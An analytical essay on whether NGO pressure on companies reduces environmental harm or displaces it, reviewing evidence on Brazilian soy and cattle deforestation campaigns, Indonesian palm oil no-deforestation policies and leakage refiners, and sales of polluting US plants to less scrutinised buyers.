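The study covers 169 campaigns from Sigwatch's records that blamed companies active in Brazil for deforestation. They targeted 36 firms, and their number rose sharply from 2018, the year Bolsonaro was elected. Data from Trase, a research group that uses customs and shipping records to trace exports to their origin, linked these firms to 3,520 municipalities that exported soy or cattle. Satellite maps showed how land use in each municipality changed between 2012 and 2023.

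A municipality's *exposure* is the share of its 2011 exports that went through firms that campaigners later targeted. Suppose a municipality sold 60% of its exports through trader A and 40% through trader B. If an NGO targets A in 2016, the municipality's exposure for 2016–17 is 0.6. If another NGO targets B as well, exposure rises to 1. A municipality that sold nothing through either trader stays at 0. The study then compares forest loss across municipalities over the next two years, 2018–19. Because the shares are fixed at their 2011 level, a trader that pulls out after a campaign doesn't change the measure. Economists call this a *shift-share design* because it combines shocks to firms (the shifts) with each place's ties to those firms (the shares).

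The comparison is fair only if the timing of campaigns is unrelated to what was about to happen in a particular municipality. This is plausible because investigations take months or years, NGOs often time their reports for climate conferences or shareholder meetings, and the typical firm in the data buys from about 700 municipalities. Once Oberthür accounted for firm size, recent deforestation where a firm bought its goods didn't predict whether campaigners would target it.

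### How much clearing fell

Full exposure reduced the loss of forest and savanna by 0.515 percentage points of a municipality's area over two years. The municipality in the example, with an exposure of 0.6, would lose about 0.31 points less. If it covers 5,000 square kilometres, that is roughly 15 square kilometres of forest and savanna. The average municipality lost only 0.244 points per period, so the effect of full exposure is larger than that entire loss, but few municipalities were that exposed. The average among those with any exposure was 0.34, which implies a reduction of about 0.18 points.

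The campaigns saved an estimated 32,275 square kilometres of forest and savanna across all municipalities from 2014 to 2023. Oberthür describes this as a reduction in loss of about 19%, but he divides the area saved by the loss that still happened. Measured against the loss expected without the campaigns, the reduction is about 16%.

Both figures are surprisingly large. The area is nearly twice what Heilmayr's team credited to the soy moratorium and more than four times what Levy's team credited to the G4. Those studies covered only the Amazon, and different years, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But it would be odd if naming companies in reports had saved more forest than an agreement among nearly all the Amazon's soy buyers.

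Two checks support the result. Exposure to future campaigns didn't predict forest loss, and neither did exposure to campaigns against the same companies on other subjects, such as Oxfam America's 2017 campaign over safety in JBS's American meat plants. A simpler comparison gave a similar answer. It covered municipalities where a single firm handled more than half of exports, starting in the year campaigners first targeted that firm. The reduction in forest loss was only 0.07 points in that year, but it was 0.43 in the third year and still 0.34 in the fifth, probably because NGOs tend to return to the same firms.

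Most of the forest saved would otherwise have become pasture. Soy campaigns reduced conversion to pasture at least as much as cattle campaigns did (0.59 points compared with 0.42). Oberthür argues that the moratorium made clearing forest less profitable even for ranchers, and that campaigns against soy traders made them more likely to be believed when they said they would enforce it. If that explanation is right, part of the effect depended on the moratorium, and similar campaigns may achieve less now that most traders have left it.

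### Three regions

The national average combines very different results for the Amazon, the Cerrado and the Atlantic Forest, a coastal region that farmers cleared long ago. In the table, a positive number for forest means less loss. The margins are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Effect of full exposure over two years, in percentage points of municipal area | Amazon | Cerrado | Atlantic Forest |
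|---|---|---|---|
| Forest and savanna, cattle campaigns | +0.87 (±0.61) | +0.35 (±0.44) | +0.21 (±0.10) |
| Forest and savanna, soy campaigns | +1.43 (±0.65) | −0.30 (±0.45) | +0.25 (±0.12) |
| Pasture, cattle campaigns | −1.64 (±0.93) | −0.68 (±0.53) | +0.61 (±0.40) |
| Pasture, soy campaigns | −1.30 (±0.96) | +0.27 (±0.50) | +0.48 (±0.40) |

Forest loss and pasture both fell substantially in the Amazon, but the study detected no effect on native vegetation in the Cerrado. Oberthür suggests that campaigners paid less attention to the Cerrado, and that pressure works mainly by reinforcing agreements, which the Cerrado never had for soy. The data can't separate these two explanations. The second would matter more to campaigners, because it would mean that campaigns achieve little without an agreement to reinforce.

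In the Atlantic Forest, pasture expanded in the municipalities more exposed to campaigns. He thinks production relocated there because traders under pressure in the Amazon bought more from this old farming region. He concludes that the relocated production doesn't offset the gains in the Amazon, because little of the Atlantic Forest remains and the more exposed municipalities lost less of it than others.

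He concludes that this regional pattern is reassuring about displacement, which is too strong for the Cerrado. The range for soy campaigns there runs from 0.75 points more loss to 0.15 points less. The region's average loss was 0.49 points, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with campaigns more than doubling the clearing in a fully exposed municipality. He acknowledges in the body of the paper that these estimates are imprecise and don't show that campaigns had no effect.

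The Atlantic Forest result is also incomplete. After cattle campaigns, forest, pasture and soy all took up more land there, so some other use, perhaps other crops, must have taken up less. If growers moved those crops to a region with more forest, the move could have caused deforestation there. More importantly, exposure is based only on the targeted firms' own trade links, so it can be used to detect a targeted firm shifting its purchases between regions. If an unknown rival took over the business, the extra pasture could appear in municipalities with no exposure.

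### Links to Europe and the United States

Campaigns had about twice the effect where the trade went to the EU or the United States, at 1.07 points compared with 0.51 for other destinations. The difference isn't statistically significant, though its direction is what one would expect if the campaigns worked through Western customers. Oberthür judges significance by whether the two confidence intervals overlap, which is a crude test. A direct test gives a p-value of about 0.08 if the two estimates are independent, so the difference still narrowly misses significance at the 5% level.

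The lower number may be more interesting because it is clearly above zero. If traders had only reshuffled their sales between Europe and China, campaigns should have had no effect in places that supplied other markets.

### Only 36 firms

By the usual statistical test, a result as large as 0.515 would occur less than 1% of the time if campaigns had no effect. That test treats each municipality as separate evidence, but all the municipalities that sell to the same meatpacker experience the same campaigns and anything else that affects that company's suppliers.

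*Shift-Share Designs* (Adão, Kolesár and Morales, 2018) showed how misleading this can be. It combined real data on jobs and wages in 722 American regions with random numbers in place of industry shocks. The random numbers could not affect jobs or wages, so a sound test at the 5% level should have found an effect in about 5% of trials, but the usual tests found one in up to 55%.

Oberthür also ran a more suitable test. He shuffled the campaign histories among the exporting firms 1,000 times and recalculated the effect each time. In 6.2% of the shuffles, the effect was at least as large as the one in the actual data, in either direction. This p-value of 0.062 deserves more weight than the paper's headline significance level. He attributes it to the small number of firms, which makes even a real effect hard to confirm. That is fair, but estimates that stand out in such noisy data also tend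 to be too large. The shuffling test also has a weakness, because it treats every firm as equally likely to draw a campaign, while his other tests show that campaigners prefer large exporters.

Much of the evidence comes from campaigns against two meatpackers, Minerva and Marfrig, that had already signed the G4 agreement. The estimate falls from 0.515 to 0.146 when he leaves out Minerva and to 0.169 when he leaves out Marfrig, and neither of the lower estimates is clearly different from zero. These appendix figures make it hard to accept his claim that no single firm drives the result.

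### Where displaced clearing could go unseen

The design has an advantage over supply-chain studies because the satellites record all clearing in a municipality, whoever buys the cattle. If ranchers had switched from a targeted exporter to an untargeted one and cleared as much as before, the study would have found no effect, so switching between local buyers can't explain the result.

Clearing that moved to municipalities with little exposure could inflate the estimated effect of exposure, because those municipalities serve as the comparison group. Clearing that spread evenly across the country would not change that estimate, but the total of 32,275 square kilometres would still be too high. The least exposed quarter of municipalities lost roughly twice as much of their forest by 2023 as the most exposed quarter. Some of that gap could be clearing that campaigns pushed from the more exposed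 group to the less exposed one.

Cattle could also have moved to make room for soy. In municipalities with less than 10% of their land under forest or savanna, soy campaigns sped up the conversion of pasture to soy. This spares forest only if the displaced ranchers didn't clear more elsewhere, or if ranching became more productive. Oberthür estimates that full exposure to cattle campaigns raised beef output per hectare by 3.6%, but the evidence for this is weak.

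The sample also leaves out municipalities that export neither soy nor cattle, and the exposure measure ignores sales within Brazil, which account for most of the deforestation. Trase (2019) linked 85–86% of cattle-related deforestation to the domestic market. That is higher than the domestic market's share of the beef, mainly because a disproportionate amount of Amazon beef stays in the country. Our World in Data's *Beef production in Brazil has been the largest driver of global deforestation* (2026) puts the domestic share at around 85% for deforestation across all the country's farm and forest products between 2005 and 2023.

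Exposure is a rough guide to a firm's influence because it ignores domestic sales. If the municipality in the example exported a fifth of its beef, a firm with 60% of those exports would export only 12% of the municipality's beef. The firm might also buy a lot of cattle there for Brazilian shops. According to company reports cited in Trase's *Brazilian beef exports and deforestation*, exports make up 24% of JBS's beef, 39% of Marfrig's and 57% of Minerva's.

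### Did untargeted traders take over?

A researcher could use trade records to answer this for exports, by checking whether untargeted exporters bought more in a municipality after a campaign led a targeted rival to cut back there. The researcher could then check whether clearing increased in the other places where the untargeted exporters buy. To follow cattle sold within Brazil, the researcher would need the transit permits that Levy used in Pará.

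The appendix contains no such test, although two of its results come close. Targeted firms kept about 75–85% of beef exports and 60–75% of soy exports throughout the period, so exports did not shift en masse to untargeted firms. Untargeted firms could still have taken over in particular municipalities without it showing in the national totals. Oberthür also repeated his analysis with recent trade shares instead of 2011 shares, and the effect of cattle campaigns on forest fell from 0.62 to 0.39 points. One reason he gives is that targeted firms may have bought less from the affected municipalities. If they did, either someone else bought those cattle or ranchers produced fewer, and the analysis doesn't show which.

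Part of the test could resemble a study of clothing imports. *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices*, by Koenig and Poncet, uses French customs records to follow retailers that had bought from Rana Plaza, a building of garment factories in Bangladesh that collapsed in 2013. The retailers named in the scandal bought relatively less from Bangladesh afterwards and more from four countries closer to France. But total French textile imports from Bangladesh kept rising, so other importers more than made up for any cutback.

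Brazil's beef exports show a similar pattern. Exporters other than JBS, Marfrig and Minerva accounted for 31% of the deforestation that Trase linked to beef exports in 2015, and for 45.5% in 2023. Deforestation linked to the big three's exports rose by 44% over those years, which implies that the amount linked to the other exporters grew about 2.6-fold. Some of the other exporters, such as Frigol, had faced campaigns too. The shift also coincided with a boom in sales to China, which could have let smaller exporters expand even if the large ones had not turned any ranchers away.

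## Palm oil: refiners and importing countries without no-deforestation rules

Nobody has yet checked who buys from a Brazilian municipality once a targeted trader cuts back there. For palm oil, analysts could see who bought from some Indonesian growers after the largest refiners stopped, because those growers are listed on the stock exchange and name their main customers in their accounts.

### From the plantation to the refinery

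A mill usually has to process oil palm fruit within about 24 hours of harvest, so a farmer needs a mill within a day's drive. The mill crushes the fruit into crude palm oil and sells it to a refinery, which turns it into ingredients for food, cosmetics and fuel. Crude palm oil can be shipped long distances without spoiling, so the refinery can be on another continent.

The palm oil supply chain is narrowest at the refineries. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) mapped 2,644 concessions (areas licensed to a company for planting), 1,222 mills and 75 refineries. Only 32 company groups owned the refineries, and the average refinery bought from 138 mills a year. Thousands of smallholders also supply the chain. They produce about 40% of Indonesia's palm oil and often sell through village collectors who mix fruit from many farms,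 according to Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026).

Campaigners could embarrass consumer brands, as Greenpeace did with Nestlé in 2010, but most plantations dealt with refiners and not with the brands. The largest refiner, Wilmar International, adopted the first *NDPE policy* ("no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation") at the end of 2013, after pressure from NGOs and customers. The policy covered its own plantations and all its suppliers. Wilmar owns about a quarter of the refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, so few growers could ignore it. Most of the other groups that now have an NDPE policy adopted one within about a year, and by 2018 all the committed companies in Stigler's data had begun to enforce theirs. *Goal-Based Private Sustainability Governance and Its Paradoxes* counts almost 300 companies with commitments on the palm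 oil they buy.

### How much of the trade the policies cover

The usual figures for coverage come from Chain Reaction Research, a coalition of three research groups that wrote for investors. Ten Kate, Kuepper and Piotrowski (2020), in *NDPE Policies Cover 83% of Palm Oil Refineries; Implementation at 78%*, found that refiners with NDPE policies owned 83% of the refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, up from 74% in November 2017. The figure fell to 78% when they left out refiners that didn't publish their suppliers or lacked a working complaints procedure. A refiner could still pass this test while buying from a grower that clears forest.

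The 83% figure is more than six years old, but Mongabay was still quoting it in May 2026. According to Trase, companies with formal commitments handle more than 85% of Indonesia's palm oil exports.

Even this much coverage leaves plenty of room for reshuffling. Eco-Business' *Indonesia is cutting down less forest for palm oil* reports an analysis by Auriga, an Indonesian environmental think tank, which found that growers cleared less than 1,000 square kilometres of forest a year for oil palm from 2016. Ten years of clearing at that rate would equal at most about 6% of the roughly 163,000 square kilometres under oil palm in Indonesia. Refiners without a no-deforestation policy had 17% of the capacity, so in principle they could have taken all the oil from newly cleared land, but a grower would also have to get the fruit to a mill that sells to one of them.

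### The "leakage market"

Chain Reaction Research calls these companies "leakage refiners" and their business the "leakage market". Much of this business isn't leakage in the stricter sense, because the policies never applied to it. Eight of the 25 largest refiners in Indonesia and Malaysia belonged to this market in 2020. The biggest were Salim Group, BEST Group, Tunas Baru Lampung, Darmex Agro and Wings Group. Salim and Wings had NDPE policies but published neither their supplying mills nor complaints against them. Half of the capacity without an effective policy belonged to smaller refiners outside the top 25, which campaigners had little reason to name.

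India is the world's largest importer of crude palm oil and refines it at home. Chain Reaction Research's *Leakage Risks in India* (2018) found that refiners with NDPE policies bought only 42% of the country's crude imports in the first eight months of 2018. For 2019, ten Kate and colleagues put the figure at 29%. Most of the drop comes from one bankrupt company, Ruchi Soya, which handled 11% of the imports in 2018 and had no policy of its own. The analysts counted it as covered because a Wilmar joint venture was about to buy it, but an Indian rival, Patanjali Ayurved, bought it instead. Without Ruchi Soya, the 2018 figure would have been 31%.

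Palm oil bought by a refiner without a policy can still be covered by its exporter's policy. In 2019, exporters with policies shipped 49% of India's crude palm oil imports, and exporters without them shipped 26%. The remaining 25% had no named exporter in the trade data. Between 26% and 51% of imports therefore had no exporter policy covering them, well below the 71% that went to Indian refiners without policies.

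This distinction matters even more for Pakistan. Its processors had no policies, but 81% of the refined palm oil it imported came from companies that had them, so the 2018 report concluded that Pakistan was not a leakage market. The 2020 report still lists it with China, India and Bangladesh as a likely outlet because few companies there have policies. The case for China relies on the same reasoning, which the Pakistani figures show can be misleading.

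Indonesia itself became a growing market, because the government requires fuel companies to blend palm oil into diesel and sets no environmental standard for the refiners that supply it. Before the pandemic, ten Kate and colleagues expected this fuel to use 18% of the country's palm oil in 2020. Darmex, Tunas Baru Lampung and BEST were due to supply 19% of that, or about 1.7 million tonnes of crude palm oil. This is only about a tenth of the capacity of refiners without an effective NDPE policy, but it would use almost all of Darmex's capacity, and Tunas Baru Lampung was building another refinery mainly for this market. Refiners with NDPE policies supplied most of the rest. The campaigns didn't cause this demand, which the government had created to support growers after prices fell, but it gave the companies they had shut out another place to sell.

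### Two growers that lost their buyers

In the second quarter of 2015, the refiners Wilmar, Golden Agri-Resources and Apical together provided 58% of the revenue of Sawit Sumbermas Sarana, an Indonesian grower. All three then suspended it for breaking their policies. Chain Reaction Research's *Spot Market Purchases Allow Deforestation-Linked Palm Oil to Enter NDPE Supply Chains* (2020) reports that in 2017 two Singaporean traders and an Indonesian company provided 42% of the grower's revenue, and some of its oil went to India. IFFCO, a food company based in the United Arab Emirates, was also a large customer until it stopped buying from the grower in 2018. By 2019 the grower was selling 86% of its output to Citra Borneo Utama, a new refinery owned by a related company.

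The grower lost its main customers, and within four years its group had a refinery. A related plantation company was still breaking the refiners' rules in 2019. This is a clear case of reshuffling. It would be leakage only if the group cleared more forest than it would have with its old customers, and the sales records can't show that.

The group later made its own zero-deforestation commitment, which may not have changed much. Orangutan Republik's *Sustainability pledges help Indonesia produce palm oil with less deforestation* (2022) describes an analysis by Trase of three smaller exporters with such commitments, including CBI, the grower's parent group. A tonne of their palm oil was 1.7 times as likely to be linked to deforestation as a tonne from the bigger companies. Trase says this is because they sell mostly to markets in Asia and Africa where buyers ask fewer questions about origin.

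Another grower, Austindo Nusantara Jaya, found a buyer in India but eventually adopted an NDPE policy anyway. After the main refiners dropped it for clearing forest in West Papua, the Indian refiner Gokul bought $46 million of its oil in 2017, which made up 29% of Austindo's revenue. IFFCO's Indonesian refinery provided 55% of revenue in the first half of 2018, but then IFFCO adopted an NDPE policy and dropped Austindo too. Austindo signed its own NDPE policy in October 2019, though by the following spring it had no plan to make up for the forest it had cleared.

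The timing suggests that losing IFFCO mattered more than losing the first group of refiners, because Austindo had fewer buyers left. This fits the idea that each company that joins a commitment adds more pressure than the one before. But two growers are a small sample, and Sawit Sumbermas Sarana also lost IFFCO and responded by selling to a related company.

### Back in through the spot market

Growers can also resume selling to committed buyers without changing their practices. Refiners usually buy under contracts of three to nine months, which let them demand maps of a supplier's land and cancel if the supplier clears forest. When refiners run short of oil, they make one-off *spot purchases*, often without knowing which mills the oil came from until it arrives.

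The Malaysian company Sime Darby, which has an NDPE policy, told Chain Reaction Research that such purchases made up a tiny fraction of its supply. Two of the suppliers involved accounted for less than 0.015% of it in 2019. But these purchases can be very important to the seller. Palma Serasih cleared about 64 square kilometres of forest between 2016 and early 2020, and refiners with NDPE policies suspended it. Two spot purchases by Sime Darby nevertheless provided 32% of Palma Serasih's revenue in the first quarter of 2020. Chain Reaction Research had heard that other suspended growers relied on the spot market but found no public evidence of it.

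A grower without a mill has an easier route to market, because its fruit can't be identified once someone else's mill has processed it. This is laundering, like selling calves through a clean ranch, but palm oil can't be tagged as calves can. First Borneo Group cleared more than 36 square kilometres in Indonesian Borneo between 2023 and 2025. It sold fruit to independent mills whose oil could reach major traders, in one case trucking it more than 350 kilometres. Mongabay reports that some of these mills promised to stop buying after campaigners presented the evidence.

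Some brands can now trace most of their palm oil to the plantation, and Danone reports 98%. But *Limited reach of zero-deforestation commitments to Indonesian oil palm smallholders* (Chandra, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) found that few smallholders had heard of the zero-deforestation commitments, and that buyers hardly ever paid more for compliant fruit. Deforestation was low in villages that supplied committed companies, but it was about as low elsewhere.

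### Why clearing fell

Despite these ways around the policies, Indonesian growers now clear far less forest than they used to. Clearing peaked at 3,149 square kilometres in 2012, according to Auriga. It averaged 453 square kilometres a year in 2018–2020, 18% of the 2008–2012 average, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI).

The refiners' policies are an obvious explanation. Ten Kate and colleagues found that 16 of Indonesia's 21 largest growers had stopped significant clearing by 2020. Seven of those 16 had no refinery and depended mainly on buyers with no-deforestation commitments. Trase's researchers also found that exporters with commitments had 30% less deforestation risk per tonne than their competitors. Robert Heilmayr, who led both that work and the soy study, called it the "first clear evidence" of a link, according to SEI.

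Six years after the policies reached 83% of refining capacity, Stigler and colleagues, including Heilmayr, ran a more demanding test and found no such effect. They compared concessions whose fruit went to mills owned by committed companies with concessions that supplied mills owned by uncommitted companies. They measured clearing for industrial oil palm before the first policies and again once they were fully in force.

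| Average clearing per year, as a percentage | 2001–2012 | 2018–2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owner has a commitment (328 concessions) | 7.10 | 0.48 | −6.63 |
| Mill owner has no commitment (164 concessions) | 7.12 | 0.62 | −6.50 |

Committed companies kept their promises, and clearing fell by over 90% both in that group and among companies that had made no promises. The difference between the two groups is only 0.12 points.

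This is strong evidence that individual owners' commitments don't explain the decline, but weaker evidence that the policies did nothing. The margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 points, and by 2018 the second group was clearing only 0.62% a year. Even if the committed companies had stopped clearing entirely, the gap would have been 0.6 points, too small for this test to detect.

The second group was also under some pressure. Committed refiners were the main buyers for 86% of the mills that the team could link to a refiner, whoever owned the mill. Trading links also changed quickly, and a refiner and a mill had only a 47% chance of still doing business a year later. A grower with no commitment might well have spared its forest so that it could sell to the largest buyers. Stigler and colleagues acknowledge that this would hide part of the commitments' benefit. They repeated the comparison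 after limiting the second group to concessions where neither the owner nor the buyer had made a commitment, and still found no effect, but there were at most 27 of these.

They think little forest was left to clear. By 2012 forest covered only about a tenth of the average concession in both groups. Low prices from 2018 to 2020 gave growers less reason to clear what remained. The government also stopped issuing new concessions in primary forest and on peat in 2011, banned clearing on deep peat in 2016 and suspended new oil palm permits from 2018 to 2021. The limits on new concessions can't directly explain a decline inside existing ones, but the 2016 ban on clearing deep peat could. Critics doubt how well the government enforced any of these rules.

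Prices explain only part of the slowdown. Historically, a 1% rise in the palm oil price went with 0.68% more forest loss, according to Wageningen University's *Indonesian deforestation and palm oil plantation expansion slows down*. By 2022 the price had doubled since the start of the pandemic, which on that pattern should have brought roughly 60% more clearing, but that increase didn't happen. The forest-mapping company TheTreeMap recorded 344 square kilometres of clearing in 2023 and about 310 in each of the next two years. So something other than low prices was holding clearing down by then. The shortage of forest in existing concessions, the government's rules and the NDPE policies may each have contributed. Stigler himself suggests in UC Santa Barbara's *Declines in deforestation aren’t driven by corporate sustainability pledges* that the NDPE policies could matter most when pressure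 on forests rises again.

Stigler and colleagues consider leakage to uncommitted buyers unlikely because, if the policies prevented no clearing, there was little to displace. But the growth of those buyers is a concern for the future. The four largest exporters' share of Indonesia's palm oil exports fell from 68% in 2015 to 59% in 2020, and Global Canopy's *Deforestation for palm oil exports falls in Indonesia* reports that newer, smaller companies with worse records on forests gained the share those four lost.

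### Forest lost around certified mills

A study of certification, an older and narrower tool than the refiners' policies, did find leakage. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), an industry body, certifies about a fifth of the world's palm oil and forbids certified growers to clear the most valuable forest. Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, examined how certification affected uncertified land in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo.

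Like the soy study, the palm oil study tracked a grid of forested points, this time from 2004 to 2016. It calculated the certified share of milling capacity within 82 kilometres of each point, then tested whether clearing changed as that share grew. It did this separately for the state forest estate, where growing oil palm is largely illegal, and for land zoned for farming and other uses.

On average, certified mills had no effect on the forest around them, because the spillovers from certification roughly offset each other. They saved about 49 square kilometres of forest inside the forest estate (range 7 to 141) but caused the loss of about 46 outside it (range 18 to 72). Certification also saved about 28 square kilometres on the certified plantations themselves, so the loss outside the estate cancelled roughly 60% of the total savings.

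Heilmayr and colleagues think the certified mills asked suppliers to prove their fruit was legal, and that smallholders responded by clearing land where they could legally plant. They inferred this from the pattern on the map and didn't observe the farmers' decisions. If they are right, the demand for proof of legality produced both the benefit and the leakage.

They found no sign that companies moved clearing from their certified plantations to their uncertified ones. In the forest estate, companies with more certified land cleared less on their uncertified land. But they could only follow plantations known to belong to a group, so they would have missed clearing on hidden holdings. Even their most favourable estimate of the total benefit is less than 2% of the 14,432 square kilometres of forest lost in Kalimantan's oil palm concessions after certification began there in 2009.

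### When only some countries act

The economist Allan Hsiao has modelled what happens when some importing countries discourage palm oil and others don't. His model covers government tariffs, not company policies, but uncommitted buyers pose the same problem for both. If a tariff leads Europeans to buy less palm oil, the world price falls and people elsewhere buy more, so leakage again happens through prices, but among buyers instead of producers.

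A draft, Hsiao (2021), in *Coordination and Commitment in International Climate Action*, compares tariffs by different groups of importers.

| Who imposes the tariff | Share of world consumption covered | Reduction in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| All importers | 80% | 56% |
| EU, China and India | 35% | 17% |
| EU alone | 12% | 2% |

If emissions fell in proportion to coverage, the EU alone would achieve about 8%. It achieves a quarter of that, partly because of leakage and partly because each group in the model chooses the best tariff for its situation. A high tariff does little good when most buyers are outside the group, so the group chooses a low one.

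Hsiao (2026), the published version, reports that a 50% production tax in Indonesia and Malaysia would have prevented 7.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1988 and 2016. Similar tariffs imposed by all importers would have prevented 5.4 billion tonnes. Without coordination, the effect is again much smaller.

The tariffs also have to last. Once a grower has cleared the forest, a tariff can't bring it back, so importers are tempted to drop the tariff and buy cheaper oil. Growers who expect this will clear anyway. In the draft, importers acting together get 95% of the full benefit by committing for five years at a time, while the EU alone would have to commit for more than twenty. Growers have the same reason to doubt a company's pledge, particularly after the soy traders abandoned theirs.

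The comparison between a tariff and an NDPE policy shouldn't go much further than that. A tariff applies to all palm oil, whether or not forest was cleared to grow it. Sellers can't avoid it by sending deforestation-free oil to some buyers and the rest to others, but growers also gain nothing by sparing forest. An NDPE policy rewards growers who stop clearing, unless refiners without one pay just as much. The EU's deforestation regulation resembles an NDPE policy in this respect.

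### Who still clears forest

Nusantara Atlas' *Palm-Oil-Driven Deforestation Stable in Indonesia in 2025 but Doubles in Papua*, TheTreeMap's own analysis, found that industrial growers cleared 311 square kilometres of forest in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, although they planted 18% less new land overall. In Papua, in eastern Indonesia, clearing for oil palm doubled to 73 square kilometres, the most since 2018. TheTreeMap attributes the shift to a shortage of land in Sumatra and Kalimantan, so it isn't necessarily leakage from the refiners' policies. For 2026, the company has so far reported on fires, which burned about 29,000 square kilometres between January and October, much of it unrelated to palm oil.

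Oil palm now accounts for only a small part of Indonesia's deforestation. Auriga counted 4,338 square kilometres of forest loss from all causes in 2025, up from 2,616 the year before (The Star's *Indonesian forest loss surges by 66% in 2025* (2026)). Of the 2025 total, 379 square kilometres were inside oil palm concessions, while more than 780 were in forest that the government had set aside for growing food (Batam News Asia's *Indonesia forest loss deforestation jumps 66 percent* (2026)). In South Papua, a single sugarcane project had cleared 156 square kilometres by January 2026 (Mongabay's *Indonesia's deforestation surges 66% in 2025, reversing years of decline* (2026)). Most NDPE policies apply only to palm oil, so a company can clear forest for sugarcane or timber and still sell palm oil to buyers with these policies. Unilever and Hershey are among the few buyers that look at what a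 supplier does with other crops.

Lesser-known companies do most of the remaining clearing for oil palm. In TheTreeMap's list of concessions, four large groups with NDPE policies (Bumitama, Royal Golden Eagle, IOI and Golden Agri-Resources) together account for about 9 square kilometres, or under 3% of the total. Companies linked to one Indonesian family, the Fangionos, cleared 94 square kilometres, or 30%, and have topped the list for three years running.

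The Fangionos also own First Resources, a Singapore-based company that has an NDPE policy and sells certified palm oil. If the family's companies count as one group, a committed producer's owners are responsible for nearly a third of the clearing, but if they count separately, First Resources has a clean record and companies not covered by the policies did the clearing. NGOs complained to the RSPO about these undisclosed links in 2021. The RSPO dismissed the complaint in 2025 and ruled that First Resources had broken no membership rule. Many refiners use the RSPO's definition of a group, so they can suspend one Fangiono company and keep buying from another.

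After refiners pressed them about clearing forest, the HSA Group and the Tee family said they had sold their plantations in Papua and Papua New Guinea. Ten Kate and colleagues couldn't find out who owns the land now, because the plantation companies are registered in countries that keep ownership secret.

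## Polluting plants and oil fields sold to less scrutinised owners

A company under pressure can also sell the property that causes the harm, as the HSA Group and the Tee family say they did with their plantations. Outsiders cannot easily check how the new owners treat that land. Factories in the United States are easier to track because by law they must report their toxic releases every year, whoever owns them, so researchers can compare a factory's pollution before and after a sale.

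### Who sells dirty plants, and who buys them

Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 deals between 2000 and 2020 in which industrial companies sold 1,105 polluting American plants, most of them in industries such as chemicals and metal products. Their pollution figures come from the Toxic Release Inventory, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tracks more than 600 chemicals and chemical groups.

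The study's index of environmental pressure on a company combined several indicators: whether agencies rated its environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, how much of it pension funds held, the politics of the area around its headquarters, and whether it had recently had an environmental incident. A one-standard-deviation increase in this index made a company 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant. Closures and efforts to cut pollution also became more likely, but only by 9 to 31%.

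Those percentages are relative to how often each response normally happens, so they don't show that companies under pressure sell more plants than they close or clean up. Such sales are rare, averaging 0.29% of plants a year in an earlier draft (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2022). Plants in the most polluting quarter were about 45% more likely to be sold than those in the least polluting quarter.

The draft also looked at incidents such as a fine or public criticism over emissions. An environmental incident roughly doubled the chance that a company would sell a polluting plant that year or the next. Social and governance scandals had no such effect, and environmental incidents didn't lead companies to sell assets that released no toxic chemicals. This makes it less likely that the companies were in trouble and selling whatever they could.

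The buyers tended to face less pressure than the sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held, 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating, 5.4 points more likely to have their headquarters in a Republican county, and 5.2 points more likely to have a record free of environmental incidents. Still, many plants went from one listed, rated company to another. In the draft, the listed buyers were smaller than the listed sellers but had less debt and a lower risk of default, so the buyers were not typically weak firms that could escape a clean-up bill by going bankrupt.

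Many buyers already did business with the seller. The draft compared each actual buyer with five other companies from the same industry that had made acquisitions. An existing supply relationship or joint venture with the seller raised a company's chance of being the actual buyer by 34 percentage points, compared with an average chance of one in six. Sellers were also more likely to start doing business with the buyer after the deal. Xu said in an interview that losing a plant disrupts production, so "you find a friend you already have an existing business relationship with" and buy the output from them (Moist (2025), in *The Pollution Shell Game*).

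### Pollution after the sale

Duchin and colleagues tested whether the new owners ran the plants differently by matching each sold plant with plants in the same state and industry that never changed hands. They tracked each chemical separately, since a kilogram of one may do far more damage than a kilogram of another. Pollution changed no differently at the sold plants than at the others, both in total and relative to output. Weighting the chemicals by toxicity didn't change the result, and the new owners made no more effort to cut pollution than the old ones had.

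Pollution didn't fall at the sellers' remaining plants, as it might have if companies had sold the plants they couldn't clean up and spent the money on improving the rest. It didn't fall at the plants the buyers already owned either. The sold plants weren't about to close, since they survived about as long as the others.

So the average sale did nothing for the environment, but the pressure may still have reduced releases elsewhere, because the same index of pressure that predicted sales also predicted more closures and more pollution control. The study shows only that campaigners shouldn't count a sale as a reduction in releases.

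Sellers' environmental ratings still rose by an average of 160% after a sale, according to Duchin and colleagues, and their overall ESG ratings rose by 103%. These percentages are large partly because the rating subtracts a company's weaknesses from its strengths and averages close to zero. In the draft, the environmental gain was about a fifth of a point, or 27% of a standard deviation, which is still substantial for a change that left pollution levels the same. Sellers also talked more about their environmental improvements in calls with investors after these deals.

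After a sale, the seller's chance of facing EPA enforcement in a given year fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 7%. That would happen even if inspectors followed the plant to its new owner, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the sale misled the regulator. The ratings are a better example of sellers being rewarded for moving pollution to another owner.

Buyers got the plants at a discount, and the discount was larger for dirtier plants. In deals for the most polluting quarter of plants, the buyer's market value rose by about $400 million more than the seller's when the deal became public. That figure comes from a small sample, since only 110 of the deals in the draft had a listed company on both sides.

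Large companies around the world may be doing the same with their carbon emissions. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, Berg, Ma and Streitz (2023) found that large emitters cut their emissions by 11 to 15% relative to less prominent listed firms after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, mostly by selling polluting assets rather than closing them. A later version of the paper estimates that these sales moved 369 million tonnes of emissions to other owners, largely from Europe to the rest of the world.

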